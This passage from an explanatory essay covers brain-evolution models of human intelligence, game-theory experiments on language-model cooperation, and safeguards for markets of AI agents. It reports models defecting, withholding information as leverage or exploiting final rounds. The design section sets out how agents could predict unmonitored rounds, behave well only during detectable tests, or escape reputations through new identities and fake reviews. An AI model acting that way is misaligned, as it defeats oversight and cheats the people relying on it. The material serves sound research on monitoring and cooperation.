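In ecological and cooperative challenges, *d* is fixed. In competition, it is the competence of the other side. The later paper González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, lists values that produce human-sized brains. Skill is in terabytes, a unit of stored information, and someone with *x* terabytes has a competence of e^(0.6*x*). The difficulty of natural challenges is 1.15. If partners' skills combine as a geometric mean (the square root of one times the other), and leaving aside food from the mother, these are one individual's chances of success:

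| Challenge | Both have 2 terabytes | She has 4, the other has 2 | Both have 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| With a partner against nature | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Against a rival | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

A person working alone gains 0.16 by doubling her skill. With a partner she gains only 0.08, because the pair's success also depends on what the partner knows. If both have 4 terabytes, she can drop to 2 and lose only 0.08. Cooperation therefore makes it less worthwhile to grow a large brain, since each partner can rely on the other's.

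Doubling her skill gains her 0.27 against a rival, the largest gain in the table, but the gain disappears once her rivals are equally skilled. Everyone then has a larger brain to feed and still wins half the time. In some simulations with frequent competition, growth eventually stopped being worthwhile, and individuals put their energy into early reproduction instead of brains and bodies. In others, brain size kept rising and falling. When competition between individuals did produce large brains, the bodies were too small to match those of humans.

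The best match to an adult woman came from about 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative ones, 10 per cent competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. It also required that young individuals who already had some skill could still gain a good deal by learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might make this possible, because people can keep learning from others.

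With ecological challenges alone, the model can produce brains as large as those of Neanderthals, which were larger than ours. In this model, cooperation is part of the reason that human brains aren't larger. People need less ability of their own when they can count on someone else's, a little like the players in Seeman's examples who leave the work to a more capable partner. This is also a social explanation, but it is almost the opposite of Dai's, in which people distrust the able.

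Naked mole rats, for example, fit this pattern. Among mole rats, they are the most specialised cooperative breeders and have the smallest brains for their size. Across mammals, though, species in which others help a mother raise her young tend to have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner reply that this help goes to the young and ends when they become adults, unlike cooperation between equals.

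### How far to trust the model

The model's close match to human adults is less impressive than it looks, because González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of challenges that best reproduced only two numbers, brain mass and body mass, and could vary three of the four shares freely. They could also choose how quickly the returns to learning diminish and how partners' skills combine. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) count 26 parameters in the later version of the model, 12 of them estimated directly from data. The model also gets the lengths of childhood and adolescence roughly right, which is a better test because the search for the best mixture didn't use those lengths.

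McElreath considers ecological challenges "the clear winner" in the model, but notes that some of the model's size predictions depend on details such as exactly how skill leads to reproductive success. He also points out that the model leaves out cultural change, so the suggestion about culture remains speculative.

The most important omission for Dai's proposal is that nobody in the model has a reputation or can refuse a partner. Skill only helps to extract energy. The finding that competition between individuals mattered little counts against the idea that people became intelligent mainly by outwitting each other. But it leaves open whether other people's wariness kept them from becoming even more intelligent.

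In his 2024 paper, González-Forero modelled how brain size changed over evolutionary time, not just where it would end up. He concluded that brains grew as a by-product of selection on mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection in the model acts directly only on these follicles, because the number of offspring depends directly on how many there are and everyone has the same chance of survival.

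Larger brains evolve because brain size and the number of ovarian follicles are linked during development. A mutation that directs more of a girl's energy to her brain helps her learn more, obtain more food as an adult and support more follicles later in life. The mutation spreads because it increases the number of follicles, and larger brains spread with it. Similarly, a farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs may end up with larger hens.

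Brain growth might also stop because development runs out of useful variation, even if nothing directly penalises a larger brain. In the model, more follicles are always better, but at some point no available mutation can add any, whether by changing the brain or anything else.

However, "by-product" may suggest more than the model shows, since the brain is still useful for obtaining the food on which the follicles depend. González-Forero distinguishes direct selection from total selection, which includes such indirect effects, and finds total selection on other traits as well. He also assumed, rather than found, that brain size has no direct effect on survival or fertility, so the model leaves out benefits such as using intelligence to escape a leopard.

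González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model's predictions with fossils. The predicted path from brains like those of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, to those of modern humans fits fairly well. For Neanderthals, the model reaches the final size too early. For *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster*, another early species, predicted brain size rises and falls in ways they consider unrealistic. They describe the comparison as a first illustration and propose testing many versions of the model against the data.

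### Is human-level intelligence usually a disadvantage?

Arold, a biologist, asked instead why no other species has developed intelligence like ours, even though flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He defines such intelligence as the combination of mental abilities and character that makes advanced technological societies possible.

He argues that biological difficulty isn't enough to explain it. The human brain is more or less an enlarged primate brain, and changes in how a few genes are regulated produced much of the enlargement. Elephants, whales and some birds have evolved several of the abilities we associate with apes, with very different brains. Many animals use tools and live in complex societies. Feeding a large brain requires major changes to the body, but powered flight does too, and it still evolved.

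He infers from this that human-level intelligence is normally a disadvantage, because the qualities it requires also do harm. Capuchin monkeys, for example, are clever, emotional and aggressive. They can get food that most other animals can't, but they also spend a lot of time on harmful games and fights, and their most common cause of death is a fight with another capuchin.

Arold also cites schizophrenia, which some researchers have described as a side effect of human language, and certain genes that help build complex brains but also raise the risk of disease. Another of Arold's examples is the long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand, which open shellfish with stone tools so efficiently that the shellfish have become scarce and small. If this continues, the tools may stop being useful.

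He speculates that our ancestors escaped these effects because their brains grew quickly and they were few, typically about ten people per 100 square kilometres. The harm then increased as humans became numerous.

The review usefully points out that intelligence can have social disadvantages other than distrust, but its main inference is weak. Arold acknowledges that nobody yet knows how likely one species is to acquire all the necessary features together. If the combination is very unlikely, human-level intelligence would be rare even if it were an advantage wherever it arose. The absence of human-level intelligence in other species is also weak evidence about why humans are not more intelligent.

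Not all of his examples harm the more intelligent individuals in particular, either. When clever macaques use up the shellfish, the less clever ones go hungry too, probably sooner. Selection would then keep favouring skill with stone tools until the shellfish ran out. Deadly fights and mental illness could hold intelligence back, but only if they reduce the number of surviving offspring that more intelligent individuals have by more than intelligence increases it.

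### Has there been enough time?

Perhaps nothing is holding intelligence back and humans are still becoming more intelligent. If intelligence rises slowly, a species may be smart enough to ask why it isn't smarter long before its intelligence reaches any limit.

Our ancestors' brains grew slowly, tripling in size over four million years. With 23 years to a generation and a modern female brain of 1.3 kilograms, that is an average increase of 5 milligrams per generation.

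But selection can work much faster on differences that already exist. Suppose brighter people have slightly more children, so that the parents in each generation average a tenth of an IQ point more than everyone their age, and children inherit half of that advantage. The average then rises by a twentieth of a point per generation, or 20 points in 400 generations (about 10,000 years). If humans have had too little time to become more intelligent, then either selection for intelligence has been even weaker than this, or further gains have depended on new mutations.

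Fossils show that human brains became very large in the late Ice Age and have shrunk somewhat in the past 10,000 years, according to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles. Brain size is only loosely related to ability, so this doesn't mean that people became less intelligent.

DNA from ancient skeletons provides more direct evidence. In the preprint *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 living people. They looked for genetic variants whose frequency changed steadily in one direction, beyond what migration and chance could explain. Combinations of variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income showed this pattern,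 and all became more common.

If selection was still raising intelligence in the past 10,000 years, intelligence hadn't reached a fixed ceiling before that. The same study found that variants linked to a lower risk of schizophrenia also became more common, which counts against the idea that higher intelligence necessarily brings more mental illness.

Akbari and colleagues caution that researchers measured these traits in modern industrial societies, so it isn't clear what the variants did for a Bronze Age farmer. Variants linked to schooling may work through health or personality as well as intelligence. Together they predict only a small part of the differences between living people, and small errors in correcting for migration can add up when a score combines thousands of variants. The study also covers only one part of the world.

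Selection has sometimes worked against genetic variants linked to longer schooling. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with more of these variants had fewer children, and that the variants became slightly less common among people born between 1910 and 1990.

The ancient DNA also does not rule out a social limit on intelligence in earlier times. Farming brought villages, and later writing, courts and written contracts. If distrust had been holding intelligence back among hunter-gatherers, these institutions might have reduced that distrust, and selection for intelligence would then have resumed at about the time when Akbari and colleagues find it. Testing this would require knowing whether the rise began earlier where such institutions appeared earlier.

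### What a social cost would predict

Many of these explanations could be true together. Harmful mutations can maintain differences in intelligence between people while energy limits the size of their brains, and distrust might add a further disadvantage to being more intelligent. To judge whether distrust plays a part, it would help to know what it would change that the other explanations wouldn't.

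The disadvantage Dai proposes depends on whether other people know that someone is intelligent. A large brain needs the same amount of food, and a harmful mutation does the same damage, whether or not they know. If Dai is right, then of two equally intelligent people, the one known to be intelligent should have fewer partners for hunting, sharing food or looking after children, and fewer of her children should survive as a result.

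Researchers could look for this in small communities where people still depend on their neighbours for food. They would need to measure people's ability, ask the neighbours separately who is clever and who is trustworthy, record who shares with whom, and count surviving children over many years. Finding that able people have fewer children wouldn't be enough, because there could be another cause. For example, the Icelanders who stayed longer in education may just have started families later.

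Comparing years when food is scarce with years when it is plentiful would help to distinguish the distrust explanation from the energy explanation. If the brain's energy use is what kept humans from becoming more intelligent, people with larger brains should do worst when food is scarce, and their disadvantage should shrink when everyone has enough. Distrust of more intelligent people might well continue even then. If the mutation explanation is right, more intelligent people should on average be healthier and have more surviving children, and their neighbours should have no reason to avoid them.

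Dai's smart players do worst when they are rare, so a smart person's reputation should hurt her more if she is the only smart person in her village than if there are many. Her brain, however, would need the same amount of food in either case.

Finally, researchers could check whether people avoid only neighbours who scheme, or also those who make the best fish traps. If they seek out the trap-makers, distrust could have held back intelligence in general only if the ability to scheme and the ability to make good traps are hard to separate.

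## Do more capable AI models cooperate less?

In two papers from 2025, AI models that reason step by step before answering mostly cooperated less than models that answer straight away. Results from 2026 are more mixed. Nearly all recent models defect in a one-off game when researchers tell them to maximise their own points, whether or not the models reason first. In repeated games, recent models from some companies cooperate at least as much as older ones did.

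The players in these experiments are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company trains a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then trains it further so that its answers suit its users. A reasoning model also learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers describe a game in words and ask the model for a move, and they can repeat this hundreds of times.

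Dai claimed that smart players earn less than ordinary ones. Testing this requires models of different ability to play together, which happened in only some of these experiments. How often a model cooperates doesn't test the claim, since a model can defect and do very well. Neither do the earnings of a group of copies of one model, because all its members are equally capable.

### Reasoning in one-off games

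*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares four pairs of models. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to a partner, who receives 200. In its public goods game, four players can each keep 100 points or put them into a common fund, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but each player would have 200 if everyone contributed.

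The instructions set no goal and described trust and future interaction as uncertain. Each model played each game 100 times. These are the percentages of games in which it cooperated:

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: without | With | Public goods: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
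| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison, but the difference was large for OpenAI's and Google's models and small for Anthropic's. DeepSeek's V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. It contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered its cooperation by about 58 per cent.

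*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how much to contribute to that group's fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent and the members share it equally. In one of the groups, members can also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The researchers ran the game five times for most models.

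Llama-3.3-70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens a round on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

### Is it the reasoning or the training?

The models' written reasoning suggests how better calculation could reduce cooperation. In the group without rewards or punishments, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But if all seven players are in one group, a token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the player who contributes it. Llama's answer also mentioned possible rewards from other players, which might have covered the loss. If they did not, its reason for contributing was a mistake that a model better at calculation would avoid.

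De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* that a model's explanation may not reveal how it reached its decision. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is more informative.

Turning on a model's reasoning usually makes little difference to how much it cooperates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation fell by only a few points. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports cooperation rates of 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.5 per cent for its thinking version. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-off games with or without reasoning. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied how long o3-mini reasoned, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at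 the medium and 12.6 at the high, though the high setting had only one run.

GPT-4o is the exception, and the instructions may partly explain its change. A request to reflect and respond again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. One of the five-step sequences GPT-4o followed also ended with a step about ensuring self-interest.

Differences in training are therefore the more likely cause of large gaps such as the one between GPT-4o and o1. Some models without built-in reasoning were already uncooperative. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Llama 3 exploited its partners unless they always cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train even their non-reasoning models on reasoning written by earlier models, which could make the non-reasoning models defect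 too.

### Newer models in repeated games

De Melo and colleagues had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. Each newer model played 180 games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54 per cent and Gemini 3 in 52 per cent. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 had cooperated in 57 per cent and GPT-4o in 43 per cent, so cooperation did not generally decline in the newer models.

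The newer models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with partners that followed a generous strategy, but in only 18 per cent with partners that followed an extortionate one. They also seemed to understand the rules better. In a variant where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' defection may therefore have come from confusion about the rules.

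*SODE* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which reasoning models ended up near mutual cooperation with generous partners and near mutual defection with extortionate ones. But the models often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected when cooperating would have earned them more. Proto and colleagues attributed the same kind of short-sightedness to the lower-scoring students in their experiments.

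Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent across successive generations of OpenAI's smallest models, but rose from 8 to 57 per cent across Google's Flash models. If greater capability always had the same effect, both rates would have moved in the same direction. Affonso found that the company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason.

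Larger models seem to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. Anthropic's most capable models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small Haiku models about 40 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the most capable models played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, once in each combination, while the small models also played against each other. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if it meets more defectors.

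The last round of these games most resembles the private rounds in Dai's model, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time up to round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with them. The models therefore differ in whether they exploit the last round, even though they can all work out that it is safe to do so.

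### Who earns more when models are mixed?

Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 runs for each combination. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less and still receiving its share of the fund. Over the rounds, GPT-4o gradually contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58 per cent to below 50.

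The more capable model does better than its partners, which is the opposite of what happens to Dai's smart players. But groups with more o1 players earned less. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. An ability that helps the individual but lowers the group's earnings can still spread, like the ability to defect in the one-off prisoner's dilemma.

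Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points and compared their earnings. Every combination of models played four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. In a repeated version, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. In another, the partners changed every round, but each player could see a record of its new partner's last three rounds. On the scale below, 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates.

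| Average earnings | One-off games | Same partners | New partners with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half of the time in most of the one-off games and earned the least. The other models nearly always defected. GPT-4o's partners gained from its cooperation, but that cooperation wasn't always intended to help them. In some cases, GPT-4o correctly identified the best move in its reasoning but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This resembles the behavior of the noisy learners that Couto and colleagues studied.

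When the same partners met repeatedly, all the models earned more, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, a small and cheap model, still earned the least. The newer models could both cooperate and earn more than the others.

The order changed when partners changed every round, with Qwen3-30B earning the most and Gemini 3 Flash the least. Of all these results, this one looks most like Dai's prediction, but it supports it only weakly. The reported uncertainty is about 0.12 to 0.16 for each model, as large as many of the differences between models. Every round went on record, and players had no information about which of them were more capable. The models also used the records badly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet.

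Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. In the one-off games, GPT-4o died out and average earnings fell from 0.07 to 0.02. When the same partners played repeatedly, average earnings rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Selection for individual success can therefore weaken or strengthen cooperation, depending on whether players will meet again.

More cooperative models aren't weaker bargainers either. Affonso found that models playing negotiation games with each other demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the sum, and that their demands were unrelated to how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

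### Do groups of capable models do worse?

More cooperation doesn't always mean higher earnings for the group. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens but earned 37, less than if all seven players had kept everything. Punishment probably explains this, because each punishment removes 3 tokens from its target and 1 from the player who imposes it. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more, 13.7 tokens, but earned 48 because it never punished anyone.

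Some capable models also fail to help each other when they would lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other players. Players lost nothing by sending a piece, and they kept a copy. The researchers told them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Players who always asked, shared and submitted their work promptly would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

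Over five runs each, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of this total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. Across all eight models, group performance had almost no correlation with general capability (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

To find out why o3 did so badly, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it evidently knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 per cent. In about 39 per cent of its private notes, o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. The game had no trading and withholding gained o3 nothing, so it was misreading the situation rather than benefiting from selfishness.

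However, automating the requests may have caused its own problems. o3-mini's score fell from 50 to 17 per cent with automatic requests, even though it had answered about 95 per cent of the requests that players made themselves. Its low score with automatic requests is therefore doubtful evidence that it withholds information in ordinary play.

Greater capability seemed to help in an earlier simulation by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a model could talk to each other and repeatedly took from a shared resource, which ran out if they took too much. Only the largest and most powerful models of the time ever kept it from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of cases. A possible reason, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), is that the models couldn't predict the long-term consequences of what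 they took. Skill at calculation can discourage a player from contributing to a one-off fund, but it also helps a player work out how many fish can be taken from a lake without depleting it.

### What if partners knew how capable a model was?

Unlike Dai's ordinary players, the models in these experiments were usually given only the rules and their partners' past moves. De Melo and colleagues came closer to Dai's scenario by telling each model about its partner's reputation, supposedly based on a questionnaire. The newer models cooperated 62 per cent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42 per cent with those described as competitive, although both kinds of partner followed the same scripts. A description alone can therefore make models cooperate less, but these descriptions were about the partner's attitude, not its ability.

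*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested how telling models how similar they were to their partners affected cooperation. This information could increase cooperation, but the effect changed direction at very high similarity scores. Models cooperated less when the description emphasised differences rather than similarities. A model might cooperate less with a much more capable partner because it treats that partner as different from itself, but equally capable models can also differ greatly.

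A direct test would have a model play the same scripted partner each time, with the partner described at random as either more or less capable than the model. Any difference in cooperation would then come from the description. To match Dai's game, the partner described as more capable would also have to know which rounds would stay private.

### How much can short games tell us?

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and web pages, so a model may repeat what it has read about the game instead of working out what to do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* removed the payoffs and gave models only a ranking of the outcomes. The models usually filled in the standard payoffs and reasoned from those. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspected this was because the game is simple or common in training data.

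Results for the same model can also differ widely between experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas but only 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's cooperation games. In Affonso's games it cooperated only 12.5 per cent of the time even after a partner had just cooperated, so uncooperative partners don't explain the difference. Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly everything in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but in Affonso's it cooperated after only 14 per cent of a partner's cooperative moves.

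The wording may be part of the reason. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labelled the two options with arbitrary letters. Researchers also set different goals. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, Yadav and colleagues told them to maximise the group's revenue, and Li and Shirado left the goal open. A model told to maximise its own points may defect because it is following that instruction. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mentions research in which the game's language and the model's persona also affected outcomes.

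Some models hardly respond to the situation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, which shows little about what it would do if it had learned to respond to payoffs.

AI agents at work may deal with each other for much longer than ten or twenty rounds. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it could see one past round, 59 per cent with ten and 25 per cent with eighty. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in all three cases, a difference that would not have appeared in a short game.

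Agents that negotiate or buy things for people also face partners who adapt, unlike the scripted partners used by de Melo and colleagues. A partner who knew that an agent always cooperates in the last round could wait until then to defect. A company that replaces its agent's model with a newer version may get quite different behaviour. According to Affonso's figures, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would reduce cooperation from 50 to 6 per cent.

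## What follows for designing systems of many AI agents?

AI agents are starting to buy, sell and negotiate with each other, but greater capability doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) argues that cooperation is a separate skill, which agents may lack even if they are good at everything else. Baumann points out that human intelligence hasn't prevented wars.

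Unlike villagers, the designers of a marketplace for agents can decide which deals leave a record, how long an identity lasts and how much an agent can lose in one betrayal. These are all fixed in Dai's game, but changing its assumptions shows which safeguards would work against agents like his smart players.

### Monitoring that agents can't predict

If all the players in Dai's game are ordinary and the discount factor is 0.9, defecting gains a player 1 and losing good standing takes away 18. A player therefore cooperates whenever he thinks the round has at least a 1 in 18 chance of being published. Publishing 6 per cent of rounds at random would be enough to keep everyone cooperating.

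This figure depends on the stakes and on how much players value the future. If defecting gained 9 instead of 1, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 2. The same is true if the gain is 1 but the discount factor is only 0.5, as it might be for an agent whose owner will probably replace it soon.

A player who foresees which rounds are private can defect in them without risk. Raising the share of published rounds from 6 to 90 per cent gives her fewer chances to do so, but she still defects in every private round.

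The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent predicts before each round whether it will be private, and is right equally often about private and published rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains by defecting in rounds it expects to be private if its accuracy is above these levels:

| Share of rounds published | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 94% |
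| 90% | 99.4% |

When only a tenth of rounds are published, an agent with even a fairly poor forecast can identify rounds where the chance of discovery is below 1 in 18. More frequent monitoring helps because the agent then needs a better forecast to find such rounds, but it can also make forecasting easier.

*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) tested ways to enforce Chile's ban on selling Pacific hake, an endangered fish, during its breeding month. Officials inspected street markets, and undercover shoppers tried to buy the fish. When vendors could predict the visits, they hid their hake, or kept it on ice and claimed it dated from before the ban. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the routine sooner. Less frequent visits at unpredictable times reduced illegal sales much more. An AI agent with a log of every past inspection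 could presumably learn a routine at least as quickly as the vendors did.

A marketplace could record every deal and wait until the agents have acted before drawing lots to decide which ones to publish. If the draw is truly random, the agents have no pattern to learn. Dai's smart players would then know no more than anyone else, and all players would average 2 a round. Smart players who make up a fifth of the population average only 0.2 when the others shun them, so capable agents that others recognise would also benefit from unpredictable checks.

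Publishing every deal would also work, because it leaves nothing to predict. But the records may contain private information about the agents' users. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore calls for monitoring methods that protect privacy.

Running checks at random times doesn't help if they look different from real use, since an AI model that can tell the two apart could behave well only during the checks.

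Agents may also come to doubt that anyone is checking. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that judges whether its inspector can carry out audits by whether audits happen. Suppose an agent in Dai's game hears only about checks on itself. It starts out 90 per cent sure that an inspector checks one round in ten, and sees a 10 per cent chance that nobody checks at all. After 19 rounds without a check, it puts the chance of one in the next round below 1 in 18 and defects. Yet an inspector who does check one round in ten would leave it unchecked for that long about one time in seven. Announcing checks on other agents as well would make this mistake less likely.

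Checks can also wrongly accuse honest agents. Suppose every round is checked and 1 per cent of the checks report a defection that never happened. If punishment is permanent, 63 per cent of honest agents will have lost their good standing after 100 rounds. Baumann recommends proportionate punishments that don't permanently rule out cooperation. If every round is published, losing standing for one round would lower a defector's payoff by 1.8, which is enough to deter a defection that gains 1. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) works out the best audit policies for agents that respond strategically, but leaves noisy or partial verification for future research.

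### Limits that others can check

An agent would need less monitoring if others could verify that it could not cheat. For example, its owner might prevent it from spending more than $100 without approval. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, whereas people can't reliably forget at will. Two companies considering a merger could let such agents compare the companies' accounts and report only whether the deal made sense.

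A partner would have to check several things before relying on a limit like this:

- **Code.** The partner needs to know what software is running, including the instructions and tools around the model. A spending limit in ordinary software can be easy to read. A language model consists mostly of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read its intentions from them as they might read a contract.
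- **Training.** A model may have learned to make exceptions that don't appear in its instructions. Knowing what its developer rewarded during training can help a partner judge how likely this is. Cryptographic methods can provide evidence of how a model was trained.
- **Logs.** These show what the agent has done, if nobody can alter or selectively delete them. They have to include deals that the agent expected to remain private, because even a dishonest smart player in Dai's game has a perfect record in published rounds.

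The partner also has to know that the agent it checked is the one making the decisions. Hammond and colleagues note that a company could claim to run one agent while using another. They mention cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a given answer, but say that having agents read each other's code has no practical applications yet. The results on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code therefore apply better to simple contracts between agents than to today's language models.

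Testing is more promising, because people can copy an AI agent and run it through the same situation many times with no memory of earlier trials, which they can't do with a human. If an agent defects in 1 per cent of cases, 300 independent trials have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once, provided that it behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Copying also weakens Dai's objection that a mutant could exploit the trust that honest smart players had earned. We can learn about all identical copies of an AI agent by testing one of them, and we can detect a changed copy by comparing it with the original. But an opponent who obtains a copy can search it for weaknesses and use them against all the others.

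Binding commitments can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is more effective if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the files. Others can exploit a generous commitment. Hammond and colleagues mention a restaurant chain's offer of unlimited shrimp, which some people blamed for its bankruptcy. Letting a person override the agent would reduce the danger of a mistaken commitment but also make the commitment less credible.

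### Names that last

The threat of losing a good reputation works only if a cheater can't easily get a new one. Suppose half the rounds in Dai's game are published, but a player whose defection becomes public can return at once under a new name and in good standing. He then loses nothing by being caught, so he has no reason to cooperate.

One answer is to distrust newcomers until they have proved themselves. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this as an inherent loss to society when pseudonyms are easy to obtain. At a discount factor of 0.9, making newcomers go two rounds without trust would deter defection, because a defector could expect to lose 1.71 and gain only 1. But an honest newcomer would also lose 3.8 of the 20 a trusted player can expect in total. This is particularly hard on agents created for a single short job.

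A deposit can replace the waiting period. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can keep building its reputation or cheat its customers and start again. A good reputation attracts more business, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct adds to the loss, but it also makes honest business more expensive.

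In Dai's game with half the rounds published, a deposit of more than 2 would deter a player who could change names freely. With one round in ten published, the deposit would have to exceed 10. No deposit would deter a player who knows in advance which rounds are private.

Fake customers are another problem. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries that record AI agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a public ledger shared between many computers. According to *AgentValve* (2026), it has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation through fake identities on three blockchains. A single false review can fabricate a reputation, and posting one costs between $0.0027 and $0.055. *AgentValve* reports that removing suspect reviewers would leave 15.8 per cent of rated agents with no reviews on one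 blockchain, and 77.9 and 86.8 per cent on the other two.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tying each agent to the person it acts for, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. They could then punish that person for an agent's offense, and the person couldn't escape by deleting the agent and creating another.

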